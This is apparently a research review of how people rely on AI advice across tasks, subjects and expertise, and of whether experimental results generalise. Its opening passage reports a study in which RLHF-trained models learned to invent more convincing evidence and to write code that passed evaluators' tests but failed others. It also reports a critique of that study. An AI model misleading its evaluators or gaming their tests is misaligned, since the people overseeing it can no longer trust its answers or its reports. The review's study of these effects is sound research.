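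Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Training made its arguments more consistent, which removed some of the contradictions that can alert people to a wrong answer, and made its invented evidence more convincing. The programming model learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

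It is less certain whether ordinary training has this effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems with the training for the reading task. The original researchers had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples did not contain enough information to find the answer, and the model that supplied the ratings was not given the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but could still learn to sound plausible.

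Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general ratings, using complete stories and a newer language model that reasoned step by step. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed at about 50%. The newer model learned little when they trained it on the shortened stories. The programming task had a milder version of this problem, with about a third of its descriptions cut off.

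*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen and colleagues defend their design. They say that cutting long texts is common in such training, and that they withheld the story from the rating model to imitate people who lack time to check a long text. People who can skim a story still have more information than a model that never receives it, though raters do often lack time.

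The critique weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading, but not the finding that human readers accepted the same wrong answers more often when the arguments were better written. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so we don't know whether people would catch their more accurate model's mistakes any more easily.

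## Whether the subject matter changes reliance

People may rely on the same chatbot to different degrees when they ask it about algebra, a rash or a moral dilemma, and several experiments have found such differences. But two topics nearly always differ in several ways at once, so a difference in reliance isn't enough to identify the cause.

### What differs between two subjects

At least five features of a question could affect reliance: whether it has a correct answer, whether it seems like a job for a machine, how much the person knows about it, how easily she can check an answer, and what a mistake would cost her. These are rough descriptions for someone with no special training:

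| Question | Correct answer? | Seems to suit a machine? | Her own knowledge | Checking an answer | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do these 30 prices add up to? | Yes | Yes | Good | Easy but tedious | Usually small |
| Which option does this LSAT argument depend on? | Yes | Partly | Some | Hard | A small bonus |
| Is this rash dangerous? | Yes | Perhaps not | Little | Hard | Possibly large |
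| Is it right to kill one person to save five? | Disputed | No | No agreed experts | No answer key | None, if hypothetical |
| How should I organise a dinner party? | Many good ones | Partly | Good | Partly possible | Small |

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot one question about prices and another about a rash. She knows less about rashes and can't easily check the answer, which should make her rely on the chatbot more. She also has more to lose if the answer about the rash is wrong, and may doubt that a machine understands bodies, which should make her rely on it less. These effects could cancel out, so an experiment could find equal reliance on the two questions even if the subject matter affects reliance.

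Reliance can also differ between subjects when the subject itself has no effect. Suppose people follow 20% of wrong answers that are easy to check and 60% of those that are hard to check, whatever the subject. If three-quarters of the wrong mathematics answers in an experiment are easy to check, people will follow 30% of them. If only a quarter of the wrong medical answers are easy to check, people will follow 50%. This gap of 20 percentage points comes entirely from how easy the answers are to check.

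The better experiments change one feature and leave the rest alone, for example by describing the same task in two ways.

### Tasks that seem to suit a machine

*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants, reported in full in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*. The researchers found that people rely on algorithms more for tasks that seem objective, meaning they involve measurable facts, than for tasks that seem to depend on opinion or intuition.

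One experiment advertised financial or dating advice from either an algorithm or a human. For financial advice, the click rates were similar, at 1.6% for the algorithm and 1.8% for the human. For dating advice, they were 0.5% for the algorithm and 2.1% for the human. But finance and dating differ in much more than objectivity, and someone who clicks may be curious about an advisor without being willing to take its advice.

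Another experiment is more informative because everyone had the same task. Participants predicted the future value of a stock index with help from an algorithm. Some read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, while others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Average reliance was 0.41 with the first description and 0.22 with the second, although the correct answer was the same for both groups.

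The effect disappeared among participants who had read that algorithms can compose music, create art and understand emotions. Their average reliance was 0.36 with one description and 0.40 with the other. Reliance therefore seems to depend on the match between what people think a task requires and what they think a machine can do, and either belief can change. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of the same research, reports that an advertisement presenting quantifiable data as the best way to choose whom to date drew more clicks to a dating algorithm than a neutral advertisement did.

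The task can affect which advisor people choose without affecting how often they follow the advice. Hertz and Wiese (2019), in *Good advice is beyond all price*, let participants take advice from a human, a robot or a computer on a social or an analytical task. Participants who knew the task beforehand chose the advisor that seemed to suit it. Those who chose before knowing the task picked the human more often than the machines. Once participants had an advisor, how often they followed its advice did not generally depend on whether it suited the task. Measuring only which advisor people choose could therefore exaggerate how much the subject matter affects reliance.

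Suitability may have two parts. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies, which covered 93 kinds of decision and more than 82,000 reactions. People preferred AI to humans only when they thought it was more capable and the task didn't require attention to their personal circumstances. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people prefer AI for sales forecasts but resist it for skin cancer diagnosis, even though it diagnoses skin cancer at least as well as humans do.

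The researchers had coders rate each kind of decision for capability and personalisation. They were comparing different studies, so other features could have varied too. For example, a wrong diagnosis of skin cancer harms the patient far more than a wrong sales forecast harms a participant in an experiment. MIT Sloan also points out that a recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal, while the applicants see it as very personal. If so, two people can react differently to the same AI doing the same job.

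### Whether the pattern holds for chatbots

The experiments by Castelo and colleagues and by Hertz and Wiese predate ChatGPT, and people's ideas of what a machine can do have probably changed since. Schaap (2025) returned to finance and dating in three experiments with 841 people, who compared human and algorithmic agents that offered different benefits and amounts of control. Schaap found only limited evidence that people avoid algorithms by default. The subject still mattered, because people weighed control and benefits differently in finance than in dating.

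*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) tested the distinction between objective and subjective questions with chatbots. Participants were told that either economists or AI chatbots had written five answers to economics questions, and judged whether the answers were correct. They did not systematically favour the economists. Like the experiment by Palod and colleagues, this one tests trust more than reliance.

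Antoniou's model also helps to explain why suitability and checkability are hard to separate. A person starts with an opinion of the advisor and then gets an impression of the particular answer. If she combines them in the statistically ideal way, then:

expected quality = w × (opinion of advisor) + (1 − w) × (impression of answer)

The weight w is the precision of her opinion of the advisor divided by the sum of that precision and the precision of her impression of the answer. Precision means how little uncertainty there is. Suppose she rates economists 7 out of 10 and chatbots 5, and an answer looks like a 6 to her. If her impression is three times as precise as her opinion, w is 0.25, and she expects a quality of 6.25 from the economist and 5.75 from the chatbot. If her impression is only a third as precise, w is 0.75, and she expects 6.75 from the economist and 5.25 from the chatbot.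 The gap triples from 0.5 to 1.5 because she is less able to judge the answer, even though her opinion of chatbots hasn't changed.

A person might also dislike taking answers from a machine, and better information about the answer would not change that. Antoniou found no sign of either kind of bias, but the study tested five answers about economics, so it can't show whether people would be as neutral about a chatbot's dating advice.

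Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, looked at two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. But the overall aversion was smaller in more realistic studies, and it shrank over time to nearly zero in the most recent years. These responses include attitudes as well as behaviour, so they don't show how large any change in reliance was.

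*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reuses some of the tasks from Castelo and colleagues but tests language models instead of people, so it can't establish whether people still make the same distinction.

### Mathematics, religion and law

*Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared how much people relied on a language model across five academic subjects. The 50 participants saw only the opening words of the AI's answers and could either rely on the AI or look the answer up, as in the later language comparison by Rathi and colleagues. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong one, but their pay did not depend on their score.

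| Wording | Mathematics | Abstract algebra | Philosophy | World religion | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 90.1% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Moderately certain | 58.5% | 59.8% | 52.7% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Uncertain | 14.6% | 12.0% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 7.3% |

With moderate or uncertain wording, reliance on the AI was about 5 to 10 points higher for the two mathematical subjects than for the other three. With confident wording, however, people relied on it more for philosophy than for algebra. Wording had a much larger effect than subject, since reliance within each subject was at least 75 points lower with uncertain wording than with certain wording.

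Zhou and colleagues suggest that people think of AI as a machine that is good at calculation. That would fit the results of Castelo and colleagues, but the design of the Zhou study allows other explanations. One question was about the meaning of "ajiva" in Jain tradition, and another was about a polynomial and the Eisenstein criterion, a test from abstract algebra. The answer to an algebra problem is much harder to look up than a religious term, so people may have relied on the AI for algebra because they couldn't easily find the answer themselves. Many of them probably also knew less about polynomials than about religion or law.

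Participants never saw the AI's actual answers, so easier checking can't explain why they relied on the AI more in mathematics. People who see the whole answer, as in ordinary use, might respond to the two subjects quite differently.

### What one answer suggests about another

People often have no experience of a chatbot in the subject they are asking about, so they have to judge it by how it did in other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these inferences. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles.

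For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. To find pairs for which they would, the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their minds. BERT reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right and 0.69 for one that also used whether both questions came from the same task. People therefore seem to generalise within a subject, but also to notice similarities that subject labels miss. For example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer to a chemistry question would make people doubt the AI on metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy would not affect their view of the AI's arithmetic.

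Mistakes also seem to affect people's expectations more than successes do. BERT predicted an average 46% chance that expectations would change after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one.

As with judgements of difficulty, inferences that would be sensible about a person can fail for a language model. Llama-2, an open model from 2023, correctly answered that the philosopher David Hume based morality on sympathy. People who saw this became more confident that it could identify which of two acts was clearly wrong: stabbing someone, or taking away a son's games because he had skipped school. Llama-2 got that question wrong. It also answered a question about consumer spending correctly but failed at basic arithmetic.

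A more capable model can do worse in practice if its abilities are harder to predict. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. A user who sees that the first model can do only arithmetic gives it just the arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. She sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus and gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right, so a third of the answers she relies on are wrong.

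The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's expectations, as estimated by BERT. GPT-4 scored best when right and wrong answers counted equally. It scored worst when the researchers assumed that people would use a model only if they were at least 99% sure of it, which makes wrong answers count 99 times as much. But its score was then 0.379, compared with 0.392 for the best model, a small one called Alpaca, and that difference is too small to support a firm ranking. The low scores of all eight models are more striking. They imply that people gave the models roughly a 60% chance of being right on questions the models got wrong.

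Current models would probably get all of these example questions right. Their users could still make the same mistake when a model's successes don't predict where it fails.

### Knowledge and stakes

Comparing specialists with novices on the same questions keeps the subject fixed and varies what people know. *Algorithm appreciation*, by Logg, Minson and Moore, did this with forecasting and found that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which reduced the professionals' accuracy.

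Specialists may be right to take less advice. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time about whether a mole is cancerous, a dermatologist 90% of the time and a medical student 60%. If their errors are unrelated, the AI will be right in about 39% of its disagreements with the dermatologist and 79% of its disagreements with the student. Without other information, the dermatologist should usually keep her own answer and the student should usually switch. A lower follow rate among specialists therefore shows that they rejected too much advice only if it also made them less accurate, as happened with the forecasters.

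Specialists also differ from novices in more than knowledge, since they may have a professional reputation to protect or more experience of software that failed. Fogliato and colleagues found that the veterinary radiologists they studied rarely changed their diagnoses, but the study had no novices for comparison. Harvey and Fischer's research on human advice isolated the effect of experience better, because they created the differences in experience themselves.

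How much a mistake matters is also hard to separate from other differences between subjects. Castelo and colleagues report that people are less willing to rely on algorithms when the stakes are higher, as in diagnosing a disease. But diagnosis also seems more personal than choosing a film, and most people know less about it. Vasconcelos and colleagues isolated the stakes in their maze experiments by changing only the bonus, but we can learn little from the effect of a 50-cent bonus about how someone would respond to advice about cancer.

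### Moral questions

When people disagree about the right answer, researchers can't count how often an AI's advice led them astray, but they can measure how often it changed their minds. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, gave 130 people in Japan two well-known dilemmas. In one, they could divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. In the other, they could save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge. About 65% thought diverting the trolley was appropriate, and 27% thought pushing the man was.

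Participants rated how confident they were in their judgement and how difficult it had been. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument against their view and judged the dilemma again. In the trolley-switch dilemma, 32% reversed their judgement, compared with 37% in the footbridge dilemma.

In both dilemmas, people who had found the question harder were more likely to reverse their judgement. This resembles the usual link between difficulty and reliance, but difficulty here can only mean perceived difficulty, because the questions have no wrong answers. Lower confidence clearly predicted reversals only in the switch dilemma. General trust in AI and earlier use of chatbots didn't clearly predict reversals in either dilemma.

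The link with difficulty may come partly from how the researchers counted reversals. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate), and a reversal meant crossing the middle. A move from 3 to 4 therefore counted as a reversal, but a larger move from 1 to 3 did not. People who find a dilemma hard probably start nearer the middle, so a smaller shift would take them across it. The researchers' analysis accounted for confidence but not for starting position.

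The study also had no group that answered twice without reading an argument, so some people might have changed their minds just because they had a second chance to think. It had no group that read the same argument from a human, either. Tamura and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their results whether AI arguments are unusually persuasive, or whether the people who changed their minds were wrong to do so.

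A chatbot may have less effect when people's own money is involved. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisors, and the chatbots gave more facts and reasons, but donations did not differ between the three groups. This is consistent with the trolley results, because ChatGPT always argued against the participant's own view there. If the donation conversations led some people to give more and others less, the group's donations could look the same as without advice.

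### Open-ended tasks

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events: a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Event plans have no single correct answer, but some are better than others. For each event, participants could press a button to see a plan by GPT-4, from which the researchers had secretly removed an important step.

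People asked for the AI's plan 81% of the time. They were more likely to ask for it, and used more of it, if they had little confidence in their own planning or a lot of confidence in the AI. The researchers measured use by comparing the text of the AI's plan with what people submitted. Among people who had asked for the AI's plan, 53% of submitted plans were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 5% among those who had declined. Confidence in oneself and in the AI therefore seems to guide reliance on open-ended tasks much as it does on test questions.

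The missing step appeared in 15% of the plans by people who had seen the AI's version, compared with 30% of the plans by those who hadn't. People who declined the advice may have been better planners, so a second study randomly assigned 300 people to get advice or work alone. This time the researchers removed three steps from each AI plan. People with advice included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for people without it.

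Even so, the advice improved the plans overall. Plans written with it covered about 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for plans written without it. GPT-4 scored the plans, and the most complete one earned a $10 bonus, which gave people a good reason to copy a long, detailed plan. Someone who cared more about suiting her own guests might have copied less.

In Colombatto and colleagues' study, advice made no difference to people's average self-confidence after the task, but it weakened the link between how confident they were before and after. They also conclude that advice made people more confident in themselves, which is a broader claim than their data support. Advice did raise people's confidence in the AI, even though the AI's plans had gaps.

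Overreliance in this experiment meant leaving something out, and an omission is harder to catch than a false statement. A person who reads that a party needs 40 chairs can count her guests and see the number is wrong. But if the plan never mentions asking about allergies, she has to think of asking herself.

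## How far results from one reasoning test carry over

Researchers who use LSAT questions to measure reliance on AI usually hope their results will apply to other questions too. The result may be the direction of an effect, such as the finding that people follow more wrong advice when answers are hard to check. It may be a specific figure, such as the 80% of wrong answers that Shaw and Nave's participants followed after opening the chat. Or it may be a remedy, such as a warning that made people more careful.

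The direction of an effect can hold across very different settings, but its size often doesn't, because how often people follow AI advice depends on which questions they answer, how sure they are and which trials the researchers count. Remedies for overreliance are also hard to carry over, because they have to make people follow bad advice less often without making them reject too much good advice. That balance can change between settings even when people react the same way.

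*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state for which people, tasks, settings and AI systems they expect a finding to hold. For experiments on reliance, six things should be similar:

| What should be similar | What can go wrong if it isn't |
|---|---|
| Questions | The result may depend on a peculiarity of the few questions in the experiment |
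| Advice accuracy | Caution helps when the AI is often wrong and does harm when it is nearly always right |
| Checkability | People may catch mistakes in a drawn route but miss them in an argument |
| Stakes and feedback | People who earn nothing and never learn the answer have little reason to check |
| People | Specialists may rightly reject advice that novices should accept |
| Way of getting advice | Someone who writes her own question may leave out what the AI needs to know |

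### One experiment with two tests

Bo and colleagues gave the same people LSAT questions and questions about jars of beans, so results from the two tests can be compared directly. They recruited 400 people and analysed the answers of 397. Each person got two questions of each kind and saw one of four versions of GPT-4o's advice.

The control group saw an answer with a few sentences of explanation. A second group also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information because the chatbot might not have all the details of their situation. A third group saw red or pink highlighting on the words GPT-4o had generated with the least confidence. The last group saw an "implicit answer". For the LSAT questions, this was an argument that never named the option it supported, and for the jars, it was a calculation without the final step.

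The table counts someone as following advice about a jar if she moved more than halfway towards it.

| Version of the advice | LSAT: followed helpful advice | LSAT: followed harmful advice | LSAT: ratio | Jars: followed helpful advice | Jars: followed harmful advice | Jars: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 80% | 61% | 1.32 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 74% | 53% | 1.38 |
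| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 80% | 58% | 1.37 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 45% | 45% | 1.01 |

The disclaimer improved the appropriate reliance ratio on the LSAT questions (p = .04) but made no clear difference on the jar estimation task (p = .4). No other version clearly improved the ratio on either test. The evidence is too weak to conclude that disclaimers help with logic but not with estimation.

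The LSAT result could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues compared three versions with the control and, as they acknowledge, did not correct for multiple tests. If none of the three had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be 14%. The p-values also seem to come from one-sided tests. On the jars, people followed 80% of helpful advice with or without highlighting, and the reported p-value is .5, but a two-sided test would give a value close to 1. If so, a two-sided test of the disclaimer would give about .08.

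The result for the jars depends on the cut-off. If people count as following the advice only when they adopt it almost completely, the disclaimer raised the ratio from 1.45 to 1.91, about as much as on the LSAT questions, although this increase too could be due to chance (p = .2). The researchers would have to test the difference between the two effects to show that they differ, because a clear effect on one test and an unclear effect on another aren't enough.

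All three versions lowered the rate at which people followed harmful advice on both tests. Only three of the six reductions were statistically clear, those for highlighting on the LSAT questions and for implicit answers on both tests.

The implicit answer is the best example of a remedy that did not carry over. On the LSAT questions, it greatly reduced overreliance and had a smaller, unclear effect on the use of helpful advice. On the jar questions, people followed helpful and harmful advice equally often. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people didn't think the last step of the calculation was worth the effort. Finishing a sum is different work from matching an argument to one of five options, so the implicit answer put a different burden on people in each test. (Bo and colleagues report p = .17 for the fall from 80% to 45%, which looks like a misprint, since they report p < .001 for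 a smaller fall at the lowest cut-off.)

The effects on confidence also differed. On the LSAT questions, people who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence from following harmful advice than from following helpful advice, as they should. No version clearly had this effect on the jar task. Bo and colleagues warn that remedies may not work on tasks where they haven't been tested.

### When the advice is more accurate

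The advice in Bo and colleagues' LSAT experiment was right half of the time. Suppose the advice had instead been helpful in 90% of disagreements, and people had responded to each version of it exactly as they did in the experiment. A good decision here means following helpful advice or rejecting harmful advice.

| | Good decisions if 50% of advice is helpful | Good decisions if 90% of advice is helpful |
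|---|---|---|
| Control | 55.0% | 63.8% |
| Disclaimer | 63.5% | 69.5% |
| Highlighting | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Implicit answer | 60.5% | 58.5% |
| Following all advice | 50.0% | 90.0% |

If people keep responding to good and bad advice at these rates, highlighting does better than the control only when less than about 56% of the advice is helpful, and implicit answers only when less than about 70% is. Current models get nearly all LSAT questions right, so either remedy could easily do more harm than good when people use these models.

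The same problem affects remedies that make people follow more advice, such as the detailed displays in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with the simplest display to 66.9% with the most detailed one, but only because most of the advice was correct. The same change in behaviour would have lowered appropriate reliance if the AI had usually been wrong.

### Highlighting that worked

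Highlighting worked much better in a test of AI search. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. People could look up the measurements with a search tool built on GPT-3, an old language model.

The tool usually gave correct measurements for the first two pairs, but its first response for the third often contained a mistake. Of the people who saw plain text, 26% chose the right car. The share was 53% when red highlighting marked low-confidence measurements, and 58% when green also marked higher-confidence ones.

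Both experiments based the colours on the probability that the model had assigned to its words, but the colours were more useful in the experiment about cars. Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair, so red numbers were likely to be wrong and a second query would usually correct them. In the LSAT experiment, the researchers chose which option GPT-4o would argue for, and the colours showed where its wording was uncertain. Wording can be uncertain even in a good argument, for example when either of two synonyms would fit.

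The two experiments also differed in what people could do when they doubted an answer. In the car experiment, they could query the tool again. Among people who saw highlighting and began by asking the tool to compare both cars, 5 of 24 ran a useful second query for the second pair, compared with 15 of 31 for the third pair. Among people who saw plain text, 2 of 19 ran one for either pair. Bo and colleagues' participants could not ask follow-up questions and were told not to use outside sources, so someone who distrusted a red word could only think the question through more carefully.

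It is reasonable to guess from two experiments that highlighting might help whenever the colours point to errors and a person can check them easily, but Spatharioti and colleagues' evidence comes from one pair of cars.

### Why a few questions limit a large experiment

Most experimenters take care to recruit enough people because people differ, but questions differ too. Wells and Windschitl (1999) use the term "stimulus sampling" for including several examples of a category in an experiment, and say it is needed whenever the examples might vary. An experiment with two difficult LSAT questions includes only two examples of a very large category.

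Suppose a disclaimer makes people 20 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong AI answer on one LSAT question and has no effect on another, for an average reduction of 10 points. An experimenter who tested a million people on these two questions would know both effects almost exactly but have little idea what the disclaimer would do on a third question.

We can separate this uncertainty from the usual kind. Suppose the effect of the disclaimer varies between LSAT questions with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the experimenter picks her questions at random, then:

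uncertainty from questions = 10 ÷ √(number of questions)

The table adds the uncertainty from the limited number of answers, assuming people follow wrong advice about half the time. All figures are standard errors in percentage points, and the total is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two errors.

| Questions | Answers after wrong advice, per group | Uncertainty from answers | Uncertainty from questions | Total |
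|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.7 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 100 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The top row describes a study roughly the size of Bo and colleagues' LSAT experiment. Collecting 100 times as many answers to the same two questions would improve the estimate about as much as spreading the original number of answers over 20 questions.

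An experiment with few questions can produce a statistically convincing but misleading result. If the disclaimer had no average effect across all LSAT questions, but its effect varied between questions as above, an experiment with two questions and unlimited participants would still find a change of 7 points or more about a third of the time. The change would be real for those two questions, so repeating the experiment with them would reproduce it.

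Giving every group the same questions prevents one group from getting easier questions than another. But a remedy may still work better on some questions than on others, so the results may not carry over to a different test.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, show that ignoring variation between items can seriously bias an analysis. They recommend statistical models that treat both the people and the items as random samples. Without such a model, researchers can generalise to new people only if those people see exactly the same items, as Wolsiefer explains in an article on tests of implicit attitudes. But these models can't solve the problem for an experiment with two questions, because two questions provide very little information about how much the effect varies between questions.

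The number of questions differs enormously between experiments:

| Experiment | People | Different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | 397 | 2 LSAT questions and 2 jars |
| Spatharioti and colleagues, second experiment | 120 | 3 pairs of cars, one of them hard |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, five experiments | 3,132 | 6 film questions |
| Shaw and Nave, first study | 359 | 7 reflection questions |
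| Fernandes and colleagues, first study | 246 | 20 LSAT questions |
| Jones and colleagues, first experiment | 123 | 30 puzzles and facts |

Some of the largest experiments use the fewest questions. Marcoccia and colleagues can be very confident about how people respond to their six film questions, but much less confident about how people respond to film trivia in general.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes much closer to what Judd and colleagues recommend. In its experiment, 1,277 people judged whether texts from a set of 678 were written by a human or an AI, and the analysis allowed for differences between people and between texts. It also let the effect of the explanations differ between human-written and AI-written texts, but not between individual texts of the same kind. Because all 678 texts belong to the same task, even this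 large sample supports conclusions only about that task.

### How much results vary between tasks

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

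Results varied widely, partly with the kind of task. In tasks where people chose between fixed options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 standard deviations. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19. The second figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, and much of it remains unexplained.

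They describe one set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that kept almost everything constant except the task. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same, but the combination beat both partners on one task and not on the other:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

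Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a result from a test that people find easy may not hold on one they find hard, even with the same AI.

This evidence is about accuracy rather than reliance, and most of it predates research on chatbots. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, earlier studies typically used systems that only predict a label. The estimates also don't account for differences in the number of items, which ranged from 15 images in some experiments to 500 in others. Still, the variation is a good reason not to apply results from multiple-choice tests to writing. According to *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), most remedies for overreliance have been tested on decisions between correct and incorrect options, and few on writing.

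Some results hold in more than one domain. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, let people use GPT-5 on a series of problems, then removed it without warning and gave them three more. A comparison group worked alone throughout. Two experiments used fraction problems, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university admission test.

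| Experiment | People | Solved after AI help | Solved without earlier AI help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments, and the difference was statistically significant each time. This result therefore carried over from arithmetic to reading, though the gap ranged from 6 to 17 percentage points.

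The evidence that people also became less persistent is weaker for arithmetic. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up, since wrong answers carried no penalty. In the first experiment, they excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems. This removed many weak solvers from the comparison group but few from the AI group, because the AI had supplied that group's answers. The second experiment avoided this problem by using a test given before the AI was available, but its difference in skipping could be due to chance. The reading experiment found a clear difference, but each experiment tested people on only three problems.

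### Feedback, stakes and people

Many experiments give people no chance to learn from their mistakes. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only ten included a condition in which people learned the correct answers. The typical experiment had one session of 30 trials with no practice.

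In experiments where the AI explained its answers, people working with AI performed 0.30 standard deviations better than the more accurate of the two working alone when they got feedback, and 0.31 worse when they didn't. The range of uncertainty around the first estimate includes zero, and none of the experiments randomly assigned people to get feedback, so something else may explain the difference. But the difference suggests that explanations could fail to help in a test without feedback and still help a programmer who sees immediately whether her code works.

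Payment can also affect behaviour in ways that don't carry over. Bo and colleagues paid participants for correct answers both before and after the advice. As they point out, a participant who was unsure could improve her chance of winning at least one bonus by choosing a different option the second time. If she switched to the AI's option partly for this reason, she would seem to have relied on its advice more than she did. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract doesn't have this reason to switch, because she isn't paid for her first guess.

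The evidence on differences between people is mixed. In Colombatto and colleagues' study of event planning, the amount of AI advice people used was not clearly related to their age, gender, education, job or attitudes to AI, but their attitudes did predict whether they asked for advice. The first result is mildly encouraging for experimenters who recruit whoever is available online, though the study had only 200 people and might have been too small to detect modest differences.

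There is less reason to think the results carry over to specialists. Raees and Papangelis found that 45% of the experiments they reviewed used tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. LSAT questions are meant to be unfamiliar to everyone, so they can't show how a lawyer would treat an AI's answer about the kind of case she handles every week.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

In a typical LSAT experiment, the AI gets the whole question and the participant sees one clear answer. By contrast, someone who feels ill and asks a chatbot for advice has to decide what to tell it, and may get several suggestions in reply.

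In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of up to two patients each, drawn from ten cases such as a sudden severe headache. They asked what might be wrong and what kind of care the patient needed. Some people used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

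When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, clearly less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

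Much of the loss happened before anyone could accept or reject advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important symptoms. 16 of 30 sampled conversations began with incomplete information. This problem can't show up in an LSAT experiment, because participants don't have to describe the question to the model.

The rest of the loss looks similar to what experiments with test questions have found, which is that people are poor at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The direction of the earlier finding therefore seems to carry over to medical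 advice.

Spatharioti and colleagues found that people can also affect the advice they get by how they word their question. In their first experiment, 51 people used an AI search tool, and 30 made only one query about a pair of cars that the tool tended to get wrong. The 23 who got a wrong response all chose the wrong car, and most had pasted in the question as it stood. The seven who got a correct response had tended to put the question in their own words. With scripted advice, the participant's wording doesn't affect whether the answer is wrong.

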